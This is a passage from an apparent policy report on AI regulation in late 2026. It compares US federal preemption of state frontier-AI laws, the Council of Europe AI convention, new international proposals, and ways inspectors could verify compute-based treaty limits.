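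A court could decide whether a state law is weaker than federal law when a company challenges it, but the company might not know its duties for years. A federal agency could decide sooner by issuing a rule, but an administration hostile to state laws could declare most of them weaker. State officials could also decide. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule as "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it counts as a violation of California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. Illinois has a similar provision. These clauses cover only incident reports, but they let a state remove duplicate paperwork while keeping its power to enforce.

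### Section 9(b) and Trahan's proposed floor

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, sets a ceiling on state regulation in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The clause would void the state's 72-hour rule in the example, regardless of the federal deadline, if the rule counted as "new".

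The bill does not define "new". A state could argue that the word exempts laws passed before the federal one, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But a ban on *enforcing* such laws makes more sense if it covers some that already exist. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three state laws as the clause's targets. A court would start with the text and might give little weight to one sponsor's summary, so companies could spend years arguing over what "new" means.

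The bill's preemption clause also applies more broadly than its duties. The bill regulates developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, but the clause, Section 9, applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. It could void a state's requirement to report incidents involving models trained with 10^25 FLOP, even though the federal law would put nothing in its place.

The clause is also narrower than it looks. It covers state requirements to disclose a risk plan, have it audited and report incidents, but it does not clearly cover a requirement to reduce the risk itself. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive, and its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks might too. The clause also leaves in place laws that apply to businesses generally, rules for companies that use AI systems, protections for minors, and rules for states' own purchases of AI. California's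 requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, which Trahan's office had listed among the June draft's targets, would mostly fall outside the July clause because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

Federal preemption of today's state laws would do little to weaken incident reporting. The federal deadline would be as short as Illinois's and much shorter than California's, and the federal definition of an incident would include a loss of control that injured nobody. The greater drawback would come later, because states could no longer respond to a new danger by setting a 24-hour deadline or widening the definition. States would also depend on federal rules for access to the reports and for their power to sue.

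Trahan's rewrite, which she summarized on 19 November, would replace this ceiling with a federal minimum and leave "more protective" state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text was not yet public, and it is still unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

Even laws as similar as these would be hard to compare. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI development over three years, including on one model above 10^26 FLOP, is a large developer in California and must publish a framework there. It would need no federal framework, because the FRONTIER Act sets its "large" tier at $1 billion in spending. A laboratory with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in spending would need a federal framework but not a California one. SB 53 therefore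 protects the public better against the first company, and the FRONTIER Act against the second. A floor that works provision by provision would keep California's framework duty for the first company but replace California's 15-day deadline with the federal one. A floor that compares whole laws might keep all of SB 53 or none of it.

### The case for one national standard

A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a pandemic or cyberattack would not stop at a state border. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence and testers that no state can match. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that even Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Without a federal standard, a few large states in effect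 set the rules for people who cannot vote there.

The industry's argument is mostly about cost. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warned on the same panel that states might define AI products differently and that small firms might leave states where compliance was too hard. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. The cost argument is stronger against state AI law as a whole than against the frontier laws, which share the same thresholds, exempt most small firms from their heaviest duties, and differ mainly in ways a company can handle by following the strictest law.

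CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it cannot be used to determine the savings from overriding SB 53 alone.

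### The case for state authority

States have acted while Congress has not. If Congress set a ceiling, barring states from imposing stricter rules, states could not fill the gap left by weak federal duties or by officials who chose not to enforce strong ones. Under a floor, which sets only minimum requirements, they could. States can also try different rules, as Illinois is doing with audits, and Congress can copy what works. Butler adds that he has seen no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing laws.

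On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating any federal duties for developers, so the vote does not show that senators would reject every national standard. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing it, later introduced a bill combining preemption with protections for children and artists. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that overriding state laws will require a bipartisan deal.

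The administration has had more success pressing individual states. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It also called for child protection plans for popular chatbots and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but the Republican-controlled legislature had political reasons to listen to a president of its own party.

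It is less clear why Colorado retreated. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it, and businesses had lobbied against it ever since. EPIC objects that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. Other states went ahead despite pressure. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it, and New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws after Order 14365.

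More states may follow in 2027. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. If Congress passed the July text of Section 9(b), that section would void the bill's reporting duty for all developers but would probably leave its child protection plans in place.

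## International agreements and proposed institutions

In early December 2026, no treaty devoted to AI was in force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the only one that many states have signed, needs five ratifications to take effect and had one as of October, according to the latest listing in the Dutch government's treaty database. During the autumn, governments proposed several new arrangements, including a board to test models and a UN institution to set standards, but none yet imposes legal duties on companies. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, rejects global regulation of AI but has agreed to talks with China about safety.

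### Treaties, declarations, standards and inspections

A treaty binds the states that ratify it but rarely binds companies directly, so each state has to write the treaty's duties into its own law before they apply to a developer. If a state fails to do so, the other parties can complain, and some treaties let them go to court or impose trade penalties.

A political declaration creates no legal duty, so a signatory that ignores it risks only its reputation. Companies can sign one alongside governments, which they cannot normally do with a treaty.

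A standard-setting body writes technical rules for others to adopt. The G20, a group of large economies, set up one such body, the Financial Stability Board, in 2009 after the financial crisis. In 2015 the board published a standard for how much loss-absorbing funding the world's largest banks should hold. The standard had no legal force, but the EU and other governments wrote it into their own rules, which banks must follow.

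Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the nuclear material at a facility on site and compare it with what the state has declared. They can do this only if the state has already agreed to inspections. The agency cannot punish a state that cheats, but it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with similar powers would also need a treaty or comparable agreement before its staff could enter a data center.

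### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must cover a system's whole life cycle and, "where appropriate", require testing before first use. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses it finds incompatible with human rights.

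Suppose a welfare office uses a chatbot to help decide benefit claims. The convention would apply in full to the office, because it is a public authority, and to a contractor running the chatbot on its behalf. The state would have to make sure that applicants could get enough information to contest a decision and could complain to an authority.

The Council of Europe's AI convention gives states more freedom when a private bank, rather than a public body, uses a chatbot for loans. The state must still address the risks, but it can either apply the convention's duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway chose to apply the duties and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the duties through the AI Act.

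The convention does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government could therefore exempt a hacking model that its intelligence service uses, although it would still have to respect international law.

Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test that might reach a hospital's network could therefore lose the exemption. The AI Act has no provision this clear about tests that go wrong. Even when the research exemption applies, parties must share relevant information about AI risks "as appropriate", including risks that arise in research. This could help one government warn another about an unreleased model, but "as appropriate" gives each government wide discretion over what to share.

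The convention leaves enforcement mostly to its parties and provides for no inspectors or fines. Each party must have an independent oversight body with adequate powers and resources, and must report on its progress within two years of joining. A conference of the parties can make recommendations, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

In October 2026, the Dutch treaty database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. Five signatories must ratify the convention before it can take effect, and at least three must be Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. Once enough have ratified, three months must pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If four more signatories, including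 three member states, ratified on 15 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The convention would add little to the regulation of general-purpose models. It covers AI systems but does not mention the models inside them, and it has no compute threshold or systemic-risk category. The EU's AI Act already goes much further. The convention might make it harder for the EU to repeal the Act without a replacement, but a party can leave with little more than three months' notice. In a country with no AI law, the convention would at least require some measures, though the state could choose mild ones for private developers.

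Paulo Cunha, the Portuguese MEP who led the European Parliament's work on ratification, accepts that the convention is no cure-all and calls it one stage in a long process (*Paulo Cunha*, Dinheiro Vivo). The next stage could be a supplementary agreement on powerful models, which the preamble allows for. Amending the convention itself would be slower, because every party would have to accept the change.

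### The proposals of autumn 2026

| Proposal | Members or backers | Main commitments | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | Canada, in talks with the G7 and other partners | Evaluate models before release | Not decided | Not set up |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | Explore a UN institution; coordinate standards and incident reports | None | Open to more signatories |
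| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories | Common evaluations, incident alerts, means of shutting models down | None specified | Signed on 9 November; open to others |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, which wants the G20 to join | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | None announced | Planned for 2027 |
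| Global pact | European Commission | No published text | None announced | Under discussion in the G7, G20 and UN |

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested the technology stability board in September, modeled on the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That would go beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system and makes recommendations but leaves the examination of individual banks to national supervisors. A board that tested unreleased models would need its own testers and access to companies' most valuable secrets, or would have to rely on national institutes for both. Uuk reports that three European organizations have asked EU leaders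 to back the board. On 3 December, Solomon said something was needed "very quickly" but did not confirm that the board would go ahead (Global News (2026)).

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control at the United Nations on 21 September. The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

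Støre compared this institution to the IAEA (News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)), but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no capability thresholds and establishes neither an agency nor a global testing regime. The thresholds would be particularly difficult to agree on because someone has to measure a model's abilities before states can discuss them, and the developer usually knows them first.

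French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants for the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the government signatories. The companies that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not on the list of signatories. Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Google and Meta were not on it either.

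The signatories will work on a common framework for evaluating models and publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and set up ways to interrupt their models' operation. Governments plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The promise on liability could matter in Europe, where the Commission abandoned its AI liability directive.

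The declaration also promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized. This mostly repeats existing law for models sold in the EU, and it requires very little in countries whose authorities have set no standards. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)).

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the Manchester Compact on 30 November in a speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants to negotiate it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 has a large advantage over the groups behind the other proposals because both the United States and China are members. But it works by consensus, so either could block the compact or reduce it to general principles.

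The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections, Uuk reports, citing the Financial Times. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees cooperation with Congress as a way to open talks on such rules, though not quickly. The elections may help less than the EU hopes, because Congress can pass a domestic AI law but only the president can negotiate and ratify a treaty.

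The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes two UN bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue among member states. Neither can give orders to states or companies. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed using the first two dialogues to produce six results, beginning with a global framework for evaluating frontier models, and warned against two days of scripted national statements. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript.

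### Does closing the gaps require a global agreement?

Supporters of a global agreement argue that models cross borders, that competition weakens national rules, and that new governments undo their predecessors' work. Cunha concludes that even well-designed European rules will not be enough without binding global rules.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The intrusions of summer 2026 support his claim, since a test in one country can damage a computer in another. But a government with a large market can regulate foreign developers, as the EU does. National law is much weaker against a model that a foreign company uses only in its own country, or one whose parameters people have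 already downloaded.

The argument about competition is partly right. The European Commission hesitated over stricter rules in 2026 partly because it feared that acting alone would put the EU at a competitive disadvantage, and the Trump administration defends light regulation as a way to stay ahead. A common rule would reduce that disadvantage. But the EU, California, New York and Illinois all passed laws without waiting for their rivals, so competition seems to weaken and delay rules more often than it prevents them.

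A treaty would not reliably protect US commitments from changes of government, because a president can usually withdraw without congressional approval. It would be more useful to the other parties, whose commitments would survive an American withdrawal.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin organization AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments are wrong to focus on a global treaty. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a treaty would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking. He believes the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behavior.

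Spielkamp is right about many of the gaps. The AI Office can hire more testers and Congress can require audits without a treaty. Cunha's argument is stronger for unreleased models in foreign laboratories, and for a race in which each government waits for the others to slow down.

An agreement could address those problems without including every country. A UN report found in 2024 that 118 countries had joined none of the main international AI initiatives and only seven had joined all of them (Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025)). This is a serious problem of representation, since people in those 118 countries also bear the risks. But most of those countries have no company near the frontier, so the participation of the United States and China matters more for controlling the most capable models than the number of countries that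 sign.

### Could inspectors check compliance?

A treaty could require independent testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before a company used it, even in-house. To enforce this, inspectors would have to find the data centers that could train such a model, determine whether any of them had done so, and confirm that the company was using the same model that the evaluators had tested.

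Large data centers are the easiest thing for governments to check. Running at half their peak speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days, while 1,000 chips would need more than six years. To secretly reach that total within a year, a company would need thousands of chips and the electricity and cooling to run them. Few companies make such chips, so governments could also track sales.

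It is harder to find out how the chips are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods that states could eventually combine. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protection. If a company tampered with one source of evidence, another might expose the tampering. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices, and a monitoring system that leaked a model's parameters would create a new danger.

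For the last step, inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if even one parameter does, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Companies often update their models, and every update would change the fingerprint, so inspectors would need a rule for deciding which updates required new tests.

A treaty that sets a lower limit on training compute requires far more intrusive verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. To enforce this, states would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen such chips running at half speed would take about four years to reach the limit, so the rule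 leaves a wide margin, but it would bring many universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. As developers learn to build capable models with less compute, a treaty on the most dangerous models might have to move toward lower limits and closer monitoring.

The comparison between AI and nuclear arms control is of limited use. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that some experts find it useful while others think it distracts from what is new about AI, and that several nuclear arms treaties have collapsed in recent years. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but copying a model's parameters leaves the original in place, so a theft can't be detected that way. Nuclear inspections have also failed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, and Iraq's hidden weapons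 program was not discovered until after the war.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Countries could easily sign such a ban, but compliance would be difficult to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after joining it.

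Shared definitions and reporting of AI incidents seem like a better place to start. Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman both asked the Council for shared incident reporting. Governments could start it without new chips or inspectors. It would also address differences between existing rules, under which a loss of control that injures nobody may be reportable in the EU but not in California. Companies could still hide incidents, but victims, whistleblowers and security researchers would sometimes expose them.

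### Washington and Beijing

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His administration had also declined to sign a summit declaration on AI in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation and risk-taking (DW, 2025). On this view, the country with the best companies has the most to lose from rules that its competitors help write. The objection is stronger when compliance is hard to verify, because American companies might obey a limit that a rival secretly ignored.

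The administration accepts some cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting in November, although the United States did not sign the declaration. On 20 September, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

China is more favorable to international governance, at least in principle. It supported the 2025 Paris declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign, and that July Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization. But it signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. Supporting a new organization is also much easier than allowing foreign inspectors to examine Chinese data centers.

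The EU and the United States disagree about both what the rules should be and who should set them. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI* (2026) describes the United States, the EU and China as pursuing openly competing visions, and one speaker in Geneva called agreement among all 193 UN members "almost impossible". An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most frontier AI companies. It would also suit Trump's preference for bilateral deals over global bodies, but it would give the other 191 members no vote on risks they share.
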